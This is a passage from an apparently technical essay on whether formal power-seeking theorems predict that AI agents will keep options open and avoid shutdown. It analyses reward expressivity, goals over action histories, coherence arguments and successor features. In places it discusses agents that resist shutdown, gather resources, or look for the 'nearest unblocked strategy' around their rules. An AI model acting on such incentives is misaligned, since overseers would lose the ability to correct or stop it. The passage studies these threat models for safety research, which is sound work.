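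If the agent instead collects a discounted reward for every screen along the way, a goal over four-pixel screens is defined by only 16 numbers, one per screen. The death history shows the same screen four times, whereas a surviving agent has to change the screen at every step. No relabelling of screens turns one history into the other, so there are no copies and the theorem gives no result. Survival can still be better for most goals. For example, it is better for 15 of the 16 goals that reward a single screen. The exception is the goal that rewards the death screen, which a surviving agent can show only once.

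### What rewards on states cannot express

A sum of rewards for screens also can't express some goals that are easy to describe. Suppose the agent's goal is to make the same choice twice. After flipping pixel 2, it can either flip pixel 2 again, which blanks the screen, or flip pixel 3, which leaves two black pixels. It then undoes whichever flip it chose and faces the same choice again.

The four histories to compare have the same first and third screens. The choices match in two of them (blank and blank, or pair and pair) and differ in the other two (blank and pair, or pair and blank). Between them, the two histories in each group contain one blank screen and one pair at the second step, and one of each at the fourth. The two groups therefore have the same total reward, even if the rewards change from step to step, so the matching histories cannot both be better than the mismatched ones.

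*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this limitation in general. A Markov reward depends at most on the current state, the latest action and the state it leads to. The paper covers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments.

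One example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. If both policies are optimal, each action must be optimal in each state. A policy that chooses the same action in both states is then also optimal, although it is not acceptable.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the theorem as the claim that every finite environment has an inexpressible task. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can make either action best or make them equal, which covers every possible set of acceptable policies. The original theorem is only that some environments have inexpressible tasks.

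But such environments don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of these sets but not all. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

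Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences over histories a Markov reward can express. They start from preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, so that some utility function u over histories represents them. The fifth condition they add is equivalent to

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every first step t and every continuation h. Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, or remove it, but cannot reverse it. The matching goal violates this condition, because a blank screen at the second step makes a blank ending better, and a pair makes it worse.

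If the reward can depend on the whole history, the fifth condition is unnecessary. At each step, the agent can receive the change in utility that the step causes, and these changes add up to the utility of the history. But Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating such a reward generally requires remembering everything that has happened.

Some of the excluded goals matter in practice. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of an agent that prefers a certain 5 units of reward to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A utility over histories can express this preference by taking the square root of each history's total reward, which makes the certain option worth 2.24 and the gamble worth 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot, in general, reproduce this kind of nonlinear function of total reward.

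They also discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Even a utility function over observation histories cannot generally express this, because whether the agent complies depends on what it could have done. Two environments may produce identical observations while only one lets the agent return. The instruction also makes keeping an option open part of the goal itself, whereas the power-seeking theorems concern agents that keep options open as a means to something else.

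Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. One of them allows any function from trajectories to real numbers, which can express everything Markov rewards can and more. They describe such functions as generally intractable to optimize. They also found that these functions cannot express the goal of making something happen with at least a given probability, with no preference for any higher probability. In most of this work, trajectories include the agent's actions. Including them makes no difference to these examples but matters a great deal for power-seeking.

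### Adding a little memory

A history-dependent goal can often be specified without a full list of utilities. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes its internal state as events occur and outputs rewards accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markov one. In that paper's mining example, the final reward is 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses a similar construction, which combines the states of the environment and the automaton into one larger state. Standard learning algorithms then work without modification.

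Enlarging the state can increase the number of endings. Suppose that in the four-pixel environment, a goal depends on the final screen and on whether the screen was blank after the second flip. If it was blank, the surviving agent can finish on seven screens, since two more flips can't turn all four pixels black. If it was not blank, the agent can finish on any of the eight. Survival therefore has 15 endings, and death still has one.

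| What the goal depends on | Surviving outcomes | Death outcomes | Share of goals favoring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 8 | 1 | 8/9 (88.9%) |
| Final screen, and whether the second screen was blank | 15 | 1 | 15/16 (93.8%) |
| Complete observation history | 192 | 1 | 192/193 (99.5%) |

If the state records everything the agent has observed, each history ends in a different state, so a reward on final states is equivalent to a utility over histories. The difference between goals over states and goals over histories therefore depends on how much of the past the state records.

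The designer still chooses what to record. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that ordinary reward machines depend on a labelling function to identify which events have occurred. Without suitable labels, they cannot even represent some tasks that a plain Markov reward can. Like other feature maps, the labels limit which goals are available.

### Whether anyone would have such a goal

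The 192/193 share is calculated over goals that assign an arbitrary utility to each of 193 histories. Almost none of these goals has a description much shorter than a list of all 193 utilities. Even if each utility could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2¹⁹³ possible lists, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about one in 10²⁸, could have a description shorter than 100 bits. In the original environment, a complete list would have about 10²⁰⁰ entries, too many to write down or store.

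An agent is also unlikely to learn a general history-based reward. Abel and colleagues focused on Markov rewards partly because they doubted that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, since the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

Chess is a rare case where people did use arbitrary values. A chess program normally looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. Even when the scores are random, programs that look further ahead consistently beat those that don't. This is known as the Beal effect. It happens because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extreme score, so deeper search favors moves that keep more moves available, and these tend to be good moves. The mechanism behind the pixel counts is therefore real, at least when the values are actually random.

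AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans optimally given its beliefs. Turner suggested that it might be far more dangerous with a random utility function over observation histories than an optimal reinforcement learner would be with a random reward function. This fits the counts, but a designer would presumably choose the utility function rather than draw it at random. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to utilities over complete histories of actions and observations, partly because a utility function that users can specify may help with alignment.

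Their work also raises the question of how to value death. In Turner's environment, a dead agent keeps receiving a frozen image, so death is a full-length history and can have any utility. Wyeth and Hutter consider histories that stop. Under ordinary rewards, an agent receives nothing after its history stops. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. If the rewards were −1 and −2 instead, the values would be −1 and −2/3, and the risky action would be better. If stopping always counts as zero, its value cannot be swapped with that of survival, so the pixel count no longer applies. Whether the agent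 prefers to survive then depends on whether it expects positive or negative rewards from continuing.

Another way to avoid counting lists that can't be written down is to give simpler goals more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI initially assigns exponentially higher probability to simpler environments and reward functions. These probabilities are AIXI's beliefs about the task it faces, but we can weight possible goals the same way, halving a goal's weight for each extra bit in its description.

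This largely cancels the advantage that survival gets from the number of copies. Take a simple goal under which death is best. Swapping death with one of the 10¹⁹⁶ surviving histories produces a goal that favors survival, but describing the new goal requires specifying that history. This takes about 651 bits for a typical history, so the new goal has roughly 1/10¹⁹⁶ of the original's weight. An efficient code can give only a few histories much shorter descriptions. Together, the swapped goals therefore weigh about as much as the original, or less once we count the bits needed to describe the swap. The guaranteed ratio falls from 10¹⁹⁶:1 to about 1:1 at best.

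Survival could still be better for most simple goals, but we can no longer use the swaps to prove it, and would have to look at the goals themselves. In the four-pixel environment, the goal "finish with a blank screen" requires the agent to survive. But "keep the picture still after the first flip" is about as short, and the agent can achieve it only by dying, because a surviving agent has to flip a pixel at every step.

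## Goals that also depend on the agent's own actions

In the pixel environment, an agent that flips pixel 1 first is "dead" in that its later choices no longer change the image, though it still chooses a pixel at every step. A goal over observation histories cannot depend on those choices, because they don't affect what the agent sees. If goals can also depend on actions, each of those choices leads to a different outcome, so flipping pixel 1 first leaves the agent with as many possible outcomes as a safe first flip.

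### Sixty-four histories after every button

The four actions in the small version are like buttons, one per pixel. An action-observation history lists the buttons the agent presses and the images it sees. After any first press, including button 1, the agent presses three more times, choosing from four buttons each time, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories. The 64 histories after button 1 all show the same frozen image, but they differ in which buttons the dead agent pressed.

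We can turn any goal that favors pressing button 1 first over pressing button 2 first into one that favors button 2. We pair each history that starts with button 1 with the one that starts with button 2 and continues with the same three presses, such as 1-3-3-4 with 2-3-3-4, and swap the utilities within each pair. The best history after button 2 then has the utility that the best history after button 1 had before, and vice versa. The same swap turns any goal that favors button 2 into one that favors button 1, so every orbit contains exactly as many goals that favor button 1 over button 2 as the reverse.

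In the large version, the guaranteed ratio between flipping pixel 2 and dying falls from 10¹⁹⁶:1 to 1:1. Turner concludes that goals of this kind produce no instrumental convergence, and that optimal behavior under them will tend to look like random twitching.

Survival is still best for 3/4 of goals in the four-pixel environment. With independent utilities, each of the 256 histories is again equally likely to be the best, and 192 of them start with a safe button. But this result holds only because three of the four buttons are safe. If three were deadly and one safe, death would be best for 3/4 of goals. For goals over observation histories, survival would still be best for 64/67 of goals, or about 96%, even with three deadly buttons, because there would be 64 surviving histories and only three frozen ones.

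The result also depends on how the model represents death. Turner's dead agent keeps pressing buttons that do nothing, and each press still counts as an action. If death also takes away some of the buttons, the tendency returns, even though goals may depend on actions:

| Buttons a dead agent can press | Histories after death | Histories after survival | Share of goals favoring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
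| All four | 64 | 192 | 3/4 (75%) |
| Two | 8 | 192 | 24/25 (96%) |
| None | 1 | 192 | 192/193 (99.5%) |

A switched-off computer takes no actions, so the last row may be the better model of shutdown. The first row follows from the usual formalism, which gives the agent the same set of actions at every step. That row fits an agent that keeps running but has lost its influence, such as a program whose outputs nobody reads.

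The exchange of utilities also requires that nothing happens by chance. Turner expected no interesting tendency in random environments either, but left the details open. In a small example, whether a deadly or a safe button is better for most goals depends on which set of goals we consider. Suppose that after the deadly button, the agent presses one of two further buttons, while after the safe one, it first sees the result of a coin toss and then presses one of the two. The safe button leads to four possible histories and the deadly one to two, but the agent can't choose how the coin lands. With independent, uniform utilities, the deadly button is better for 19/36 of goals, or about 53%. Among goals that value only one history, the safe button is better for four of the six.

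### Goals that ignore actions

The goal "finish with a blank screen" gives utility 1 to every history that ends with a blank screen and 0 to the rest. Ten of the 64 histories after button 2 end this way, and none of those after button 1 do. The exchange produces a goal under which button 1 is better than button 2, but that goal rewards ten particular sequences of presses by a dead agent looking at a frozen image. A goal over observations can't reward only those ten sequences, because it has to give all 64 dead histories the same utility.

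Ignoring actions is therefore a feature map that merges the 64 dead histories into one feature and keeps the surviving histories separate. The count is again 192 surviving features to one dead one, and the exchange can now turn a permitted goal into one that is not permitted.

Goals over action-observation histories show no tendency to favor survival, even though they include all the goals that ignore actions, and nearly all of those do favor it. This is possible because goals that ignore actions are a tiny share of the larger set. If every utility is either 0 or 1, there are 2²⁵⁶ goals over the 256 histories. Only 2¹⁹³ of them, about one in 9 × 10¹⁸, give the dead histories equal utility, as any goal that ignores actions must. If utilities can be any real numbers and are drawn from a continuous distribution, the share is zero.

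Such goals are rare in this count, but they need not be rare in practice. A designer who asks for a blank screen has chosen one of them, and probably never considered rewarding a dead agent's presses. The count over all 256 histories describes goals that come from a process with no bias toward ignoring actions, and it is hard to think of a realistic process like that.

### Worlds that record every action

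The environment can also remove the distinction between actions and observations. Suppose the image has an extra strip that records every press, including those made after the agent dies. Each of the 256 sequences of presses then produces a different sequence of images and a different final image. Goals over observations or final states therefore behave like goals over actions. Each first button leads to 64 outcomes, so the exchange works again.

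Turner makes this point about any fully observed world with time-reversible dynamics. "Time-reversible" here has to mean that the present state determines both the previous state and the action taken, so different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. The ordinary four-pixel image does not meet this condition. The agent can undo any flip by repeating it, but flipping pixel 2 and then 3 leads to the same image as flipping 3 and then 2.

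Full observability matters too. If the camera doesn't show the strip, the strip still records every press, but the histories in which the agent dies look alike again, so the tendency to favor survival found for goals over observations returns. A goal over "states" can therefore favor survival strongly or not at all, depending on whether the states include traces of everything the agent did.

### What coherence predicts

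A long-running debate about advanced AI depends on the same choice of features. People use coherence arguments to predict how a capable agent will behave from the consistency of its preferences. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap a red ticket for a blue one, another cent to swap blue for green, and a third to swap green for red. It ends up with its original ticket and three cents less. The argument is that an advanced agent would not lose money this way, so it would act as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Many people then infer that the agent would pursue goals in a worrying way, by gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

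The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejects that last inference. In Grace's (2021) reconstruction of his argument, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Shah argues that any observable behavior is consistent with maximizing expected utility, so knowing that an agent maximizes expected utility implies nothing about what it will do, including whether it will act in a goal-directed way.

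Any policy maximizes some utility function that depends on the agent's own actions. One such function gives the agent one unit of utility whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes for the history so far. No other policy can get more utility per step. For example, a creature that only twitches on the floor maximizes a utility function that rewards each twitch it makes.

The proof needs a small repair if the agent can no longer press buttons once it dies. Under the policy "always press button 1", the agent gets one unit of utility and dies. If it pressed button 2 first, it would lose that unit but survive to press button 1 three times, getting three units. The utility function should therefore give nothing after the first departure from the policy. It then rewards following the policy now, and the agent has no reason to stay alive so that it can follow the policy more often.

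With this repair, the premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if "implies nothing" means "rules nothing out". A behavior can be possible but very unlikely. For example, some goals over observation histories make death optimal, but with independent utilities only one in 193 does.

Turner made this reply precise in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*. "VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that preferences satisfying four axioms correspond to a utility function, unique except for its zero point and scale. Turner proves that relabelling the outcomes in a coherent preference ordering relabels them the same way in its utility function. The share of an orbit that favors keeping options open is therefore the same for preference orderings as for utility functions. Turner infers that where the power-seeking theorems apply,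 coherence is evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. He agrees that coherence does not help predict an agent's behavior when its preferences are over action-observation histories.

How much evidence an agent's first button press gives about whether it is coherent or pressing at random depends on what a coherent agent would have preferences over. An agent that presses at random survives its first press three times in four. A coherent agent with preferences over observation histories survives with probability 192/193, if every assignment of utilities is as likely as its reshufflings. Button 1 is the one the agent does not survive, so seeing an agent press it is about 48 times as likely if the agent is pressing at random. A coherent agent with preferences over action-observation histories also survives three times in four, so the first press gives no evidence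 about whether the agent is coherent or random.

Shah and Turner are therefore both right about the sets of goals they consider. Turner's reply still requires a reason to think that the agent's preferences don't depend on its actions, since coherence doesn't imply this.

### Preferences over final states

If goals can depend only on the final state, coherence does rule out some behavior. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) proved this for deterministic environments in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They showed that some complete policies, which specify what the agent would do in every situation, are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable.

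In the four-pixel image, suppose a surviving agent has one flip left. If only pixel 2 is black, it flips pixel 2 and finishes with a blank screen. If only pixel 3 is black, it flips pixel 2 and finishes with pixels 2 and 3 black. It could have reached either ending from either position, so if both choices are optimal, the two endings must have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell chain such equalities together. If these equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values all final states equally.

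Goals over histories remove the inconsistency, because an agent might value a blank screen after one position and a pair after the other. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about rewards at earlier steps. If we can choose those rewards freely, we can reward whatever the agent does enough to outweigh anything that comes later. They conclude that an incoherent system can look like a utility maximizer only if short-range objectives dominate its behavior.

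The theorem also depends on different routes leading to the same final state. If the world records every press and the agent always starts from the same state, only one route leads to each final state. No two situations then offer the same pair of final states, so no policy can reveal an inconsistency. The record of actions that removes the power-seeking tendency therefore also makes this theorem uninformative.

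### Pressure from conflicting preferences

Grace argues that coherence matters even if an observer could justify any behavior, because coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs as well as on what it does. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. If the program actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, but weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

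She compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We expect only the second car to drive off, once its couple settles the argument.

Pressure to resolve such conflicts could come from the agent itself, from the people or selection processes that produce it, or from competition with more coherent agents. To get from coherence to goal-directedness, Grace also needs the premise that an agent's preferences usually change little when it makes them coherent. If a creature values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It then pursues much the same ends more effectively, because it wastes less.

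This is plausible for an agent that begins with preferences about outcomes, and Grace expects AI systems to begin with concerns such as money, points and clicks. But an agent that starts with conflicting rules about how to behave should end up with consistent rules. Grace notes that a creature that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal reason to change. The pressure she describes strengthens whatever concern for outcomes an agent already has, but does little to explain where that concern comes from.

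Grace does not claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She says that the strength of the pressure is unknown and that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. A system without anything like preferences may not be subject to the pressure at all, although the people who build it might be. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness.

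### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step. People often cite theorems as proof that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none of them states this about agents.

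The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, only establishes which preferences a utility function can represent, and doesn't address dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are transitive and complete.

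The axiom Thornley doubts most is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

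The usual argument against gaps is a money pump. The agent can keep the egg or swap it for the album, and if it swaps, it can then trade the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but making both leaves it with the egg and a dollar less. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. So if it swaps the egg for the album, it then keeps the album. He proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work backward from its later choices.

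The policy makes the agent's choice depend on its past. An agent that was never offered the full egg may take either the album or the egg minus a dollar, while one that turned the full egg down must keep the album. Thornley's question is whether advanced agents will have complete preferences, and an agent that can avoid losses by remembering what it turned down is under less pressure to complete its preferences. This holds even if the policy is a poor standard of rationality because the full egg is gone by the time of the choice and should no longer matter.

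Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which appeared the following year, does not settle this dispute. It uses revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices, so an agent that sometimes picks the egg over the album and sometimes the album over the egg counts as valuing them equally. If its choice still varies when the egg comes with a dollar, then the album, the egg, and the egg with a dollar must all have equal value. Yet the agent may always take the dollar when that is the only difference between two options. The inferred values are consistent with its choices but leave out its reliable preference for the dollar.

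Thornley is right about the theorems he lists, and his policy also blocks the obvious repair of adding a money pump for completeness to the Complete Class Theorem. But an agent with gaps in its preferences can still seek power. It may strictly prefer every outcome in which it keeps running, and have gaps only between eggs and albums. Whether gaps affect shutdown depends on where they are, so some designers want to place them between outcomes that differ in when the agent shuts down.

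### Caring about the future

The debate leaves open why an agent's preferences should be about future states. In a comment on Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, the researcher Steven Byrnes suggests asking whether minds care about what happens in the future, instead of whether they act like expected-utility maximizers. An agent can also care about following norms, being helpful or what kind of person it is. According to Byrnes, caring about the future leads to instrumental convergence unless another concern overrides it.

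A rule about conduct can sound almost like a goal about the future. An agent can follow the rule "Don't lie" by not lying now. If its goal is instead "Make sure there are as few lies as possible", it might have reason to stay in operation, gain influence over people, or even tell one lie to prevent ten.

Competence gives one reason to expect agents to have preferences about the future. Byrnes argues that a mind without them would not look smart, because its behavior would seem mechanical instead of intentional. The pixel agent's random twitching fits this description, and nobody would pay for a system like that. People want AI systems that produce working software or cure diseases, and they tend to train them by grading results. But this supports only the claim that capable agents will care about the future to some extent. They could also care about how they act, as humans do when they keep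 promises.

Simplicity is a weaker reason. It rules out the twitching agents, whose goals are too long to write down, but many rules about conduct are short. For example, "always press button 2" is as short as "finish with a blank screen".

Goals about distant outcomes may also lead to power-seeking for a reason that doesn't depend on counting them. Turner quotes an argument by Wentworth based on real-time strategy games, in which players can create or destroy units and buildings given enough time. In the long run, only a few resource totals matter, so players who want to control anything far in the future have to compete for the same resources. This would explain why agents with distant goals want similar things, but it is not a reason to expect agents to have distant goals.

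Competition might favor agents that care only about the distant future. Byrnes writes that, other things being equal, they will outcompete agents that also care about other things. This follows from his definition of outcompeting as having more effect on the distant future. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. Salamon doubts that this amounts to winning in the ordinary sense. A mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might do better by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general, since supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. Its successors would then have different values from its own.

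Some people also suspect that even a weak concern for the future would eventually displace concerns about conduct as an agent became smarter and more reflective. Byrnes has seen no convincing argument for this. An agent that wants to be honest would judge a plan to remove its own honesty by its present values, and so would rate the plan badly. This reasoning applies to deliberate self-modification, but not to gradual change or to plans that satisfy only the letter of the rules. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* raises the concern about such plans for agents that care about conduct but also have some long-term goals. Such an agent could look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the most effective plan for its long-term goals that its rules happen not to forbid.

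## Goals over a few weighted features

A goal that ignores the agent's actions can still give every observation history its own utility, but designers usually specify only weights on a few features. Whether most of the resulting goals favor keeping options open depends on which features the designers list and which signs the weights can have.

Turner illustrates this with a small gridworld. From the start, the agent can go left to a blank square and then to a triangle, or right to another blank square and then to either a circle or a star. It can't go back, but it can stay on any square indefinitely. The feature map records only the shape under the agent. It maps the triangle to (1, 0, 0), the circle to (0, 1, 0), the star to (0, 0, 1) and every blank square, including the start, to (0, 0, 0). A goal is then a list of three weights.

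### Successor features

Once we know a policy's expected feature total, we can work out its value under any weights without running it again. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning method on this. In its simplest form, their definition of the successor features of an action a in a state s, under a policy π, is

ψ(s, a) = E[x(s₁) + γ x(s₂) + γ² x(s₃) + …],

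where s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the states the agent visits if it takes a in s and then follows π. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward over the same states. If the reward is w·x, then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that steps from the right-hand blank square onto the circle and stays there has successor features (0, 10, 0). If it chooses the star instead, they are (0, 0, 10). With weights of 5 for triangles, 2 for circles and 3 for stars, the circle is worth 20 and the star 30. If the weight on circles rises to 4, the circle is worth 40, and the agent can calculate this without taking another step.

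An agent can learn ψ with the same methods that learn a policy's value, because each feature behaves like a separate reward. The discounted total of each feature is its value in the next state plus γ times the discounted total from that state onward. For the circle, this gives 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10.

Peter Dayan introduced the case with one feature per state in 1993 and called it the "successor representation". In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) write it as a table in which each row is the state occupancy for one starting state.

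Even in this case, many of the features may be unnecessary. Barreto and colleagues point out that if rewards are nonzero in only a few places, ψ needs only one entry for each of those places. The gridworld has six squares, but three features are enough if goals never reward a blank square.

### Reusing old policies

Barreto and colleagues use successor features to transfer policies from one goal to another. They consider environments that stay the same while the weights change. For example, an animal values food and water differently depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty, and a factory may make the same products while their prices vary.

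The agent stores the policy it learned for each old goal, along with that policy's successor features ψᵢ. When it gets new weights w, it chooses the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w.

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. They prove that if the stored features are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. They also bound how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ, the loss is at most

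2 · x_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ / (1 − γ),

where x_max is the length of the longest feature list. An agent should therefore do well on a new goal that is close to one it has already solved. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extended the guarantees to goals that are not weighted sums of the features.

Even in the gridworld, an agent that reuses old policies can fail at a goal that is far from its old ones. Suppose the agent has one policy that heads for the triangle and another that heads for the circle, and both stay put if they can't reach their shape. The weights then change to 1 for stars and 0 for everything else. On the right-hand blank square, stepping onto the star and then following either policy leaves the agent on the star, so it takes that step. From the start, however, no single move followed by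 a stored policy reaches the star. Left and right both have a value of zero, so the agent may go left, and then it can never reach the star. Keeping options open is best for this goal, but an agent that reuses policies may not do it.

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on a sequence of 250 tasks in a simulated four-room space, where an agent had to reach a target region while picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The method's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as learning each task without reuse. At the start of every task, the researchers drew a new reward for each of three classes of object, uniformly between −1 and 1, so an object was as likely to be harmful as valuable. The signs of the weights also matter a great deal for power-seeking.

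### Features that nobody chose

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent has to pursue a new goal without further training or planning. Many methods learn the features from transitions alone, before the agent receives any meaningful reward. They also train a family of policies, one for each list of weights. When the agent is later given a reward function, it converts the function into weights and runs the matching policy.

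The new reward function may not be a weighted sum of the features, so the agent uses the closest weighted sum instead. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step as a simple linear regression of the reward onto the features. After that, the agent's goal consists only of the weights. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) likewise states that the weights fully encode the reward once the features are fixed, and that several zero-shot methods differ only in the features they use.

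The regression can erase a goal entirely. For example, a goal might give a reward of 1 for staying on the left-hand blank square and 0 everywhere else. All blank squares have the features (0, 0, 0), so no weights can distinguish this one from the others. The best-fitting weights are all zero, so the agent is indifferent among all the squares in the gridworld.

In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) state that their features allow all rewards of the form x(s)·z, where z can be any list of numbers of the right length. They therefore call the feature map x a "task encoder". Their system learns this map by prediction. One network encodes states as lists of numbers, and another predicts the discounted average of the encodings that a given policy will produce. The system trains on single recorded steps, without rewards.

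The system also has a separate encoder for control. A robot in a building may need to know its joint positions and velocities to move, while its tasks depend on the building's layout. On 65 locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks, TD-JEPA matched or outperformed the best earlier zero-shot methods.

Di Ventura and colleagues call the dependence on features "the curse of φ", after the usual symbol for the feature map. Many methods train the features with one objective and the successor features with another. The feature objective determines which rewards the agent can represent accurately, and nothing ensures that the resulting features suit the successor-feature objective.

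Forward-backward representations avoid a separate objective for the features by approximating the table of future visits directly, as a product of two learned functions. Di Ventura and colleagues write that this approach can in theory represent any reward function. In practice, it still compresses each reward function into a fixed number of weights, so two reward functions with the same weights get the same policy. Di Ventura and colleagues compared methods in a gridworld with 104 squares, small enough to calculate every error exactly, and found that the methods had similar total errors from different sources.

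Which features are best depends on the goals the agent will face. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, considered three kinds of random goal: reaching a random state, random Gaussian rewards everywhere, and a few rewards with random signs scattered across the environment. But Ollivier found that the same features are best for all three, assuming that policies stay close to a reference policy. When γ is close to 1 and the environment is deterministic, these features capture the long-range pattern of the reward function. An agent with only a few of them would mostly fail to represent a goal that depends on sharp differences between neighboring states.

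### From one half to two thirds

To find out whether most possible goals lead the agent left or right, we have to compare the feature totals on each side. Under average reward, only the square where the agent settles matters. The agent can settle on two squares on the left side of Turner's gridworld, the blank one and the triangle, and on three on the right.

If every square can have its own reward, the right side contains one copy of the left, which we get by swapping the two blank squares and swapping the triangle with the circle. By the n/(n+1) bound, right is then at least as good as left for at least half of every orbit. The actual share is at least 3/5, because the highest of the five rewards lands on the right in three fifths of the reshufflings. The bound is lower because it counts only whole copies.

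With shape features, the left set contains the totals (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the right set contains (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Swapping triangles with either circles or stars turns the left set into part of the right set. The right set therefore contains two copies of the left set, and the guarantee rises to two thirds of every orbit.

The extra copy appears because of the blank squares. When every square has its own reward, each copy of the left side has to include a blank square or a substitute. Two copies would need four squares, and the right side has only three. In the shape version, every blank square has the total (0, 0, 0). Swapping features doesn't change that total, so both copies can use the same blank square. Turner and Tadepalli's definition deliberately allows this overlap, and they note that their results would otherwise not cover cases where the copies share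 such a constant vector.

The two-thirds guarantee counts ties in favor of right. Suppose the three weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which is symmetric about zero. All three are negative with probability 1/8. Left and right then tie, because the agent's best option is to stand on a blank square, which it can do on either side. If at least one weight is positive, the agent goes to the shape with the highest weight, which is equally likely to be any of the three.

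| Signs of the weights | Probability | Right strictly better | Left strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| At least one positive | 7/8 | 7/12 | 7/24 | 0 |
| All goals | 1 | 7/12 (58.3%) | 7/24 (29.2%) | 1/8 (12.5%) |

Right is strictly better for twice as many goals as left is. It is at least as good as left for 7/12 + 1/8 = 17/24 of the goals, or about 71%, which is consistent with the guarantee.

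The shares also depend on how often weights are positive. If each weight is positive with probability 1/10 instead of 1/2, about 73% of goals are ties, 18% favor right and 9% favor left. Goals that favor right still outnumber those that favor left two to one, but most goals no longer give the agent a reason to prefer one side over the other.

Using fewer features strengthened the guarantee here because the map merged the blank squares and kept the shapes apart. Merging the wrong outcomes can weaken it, as would happen with a map that records only whether the agent is alive.

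### Swapping states and swapping features

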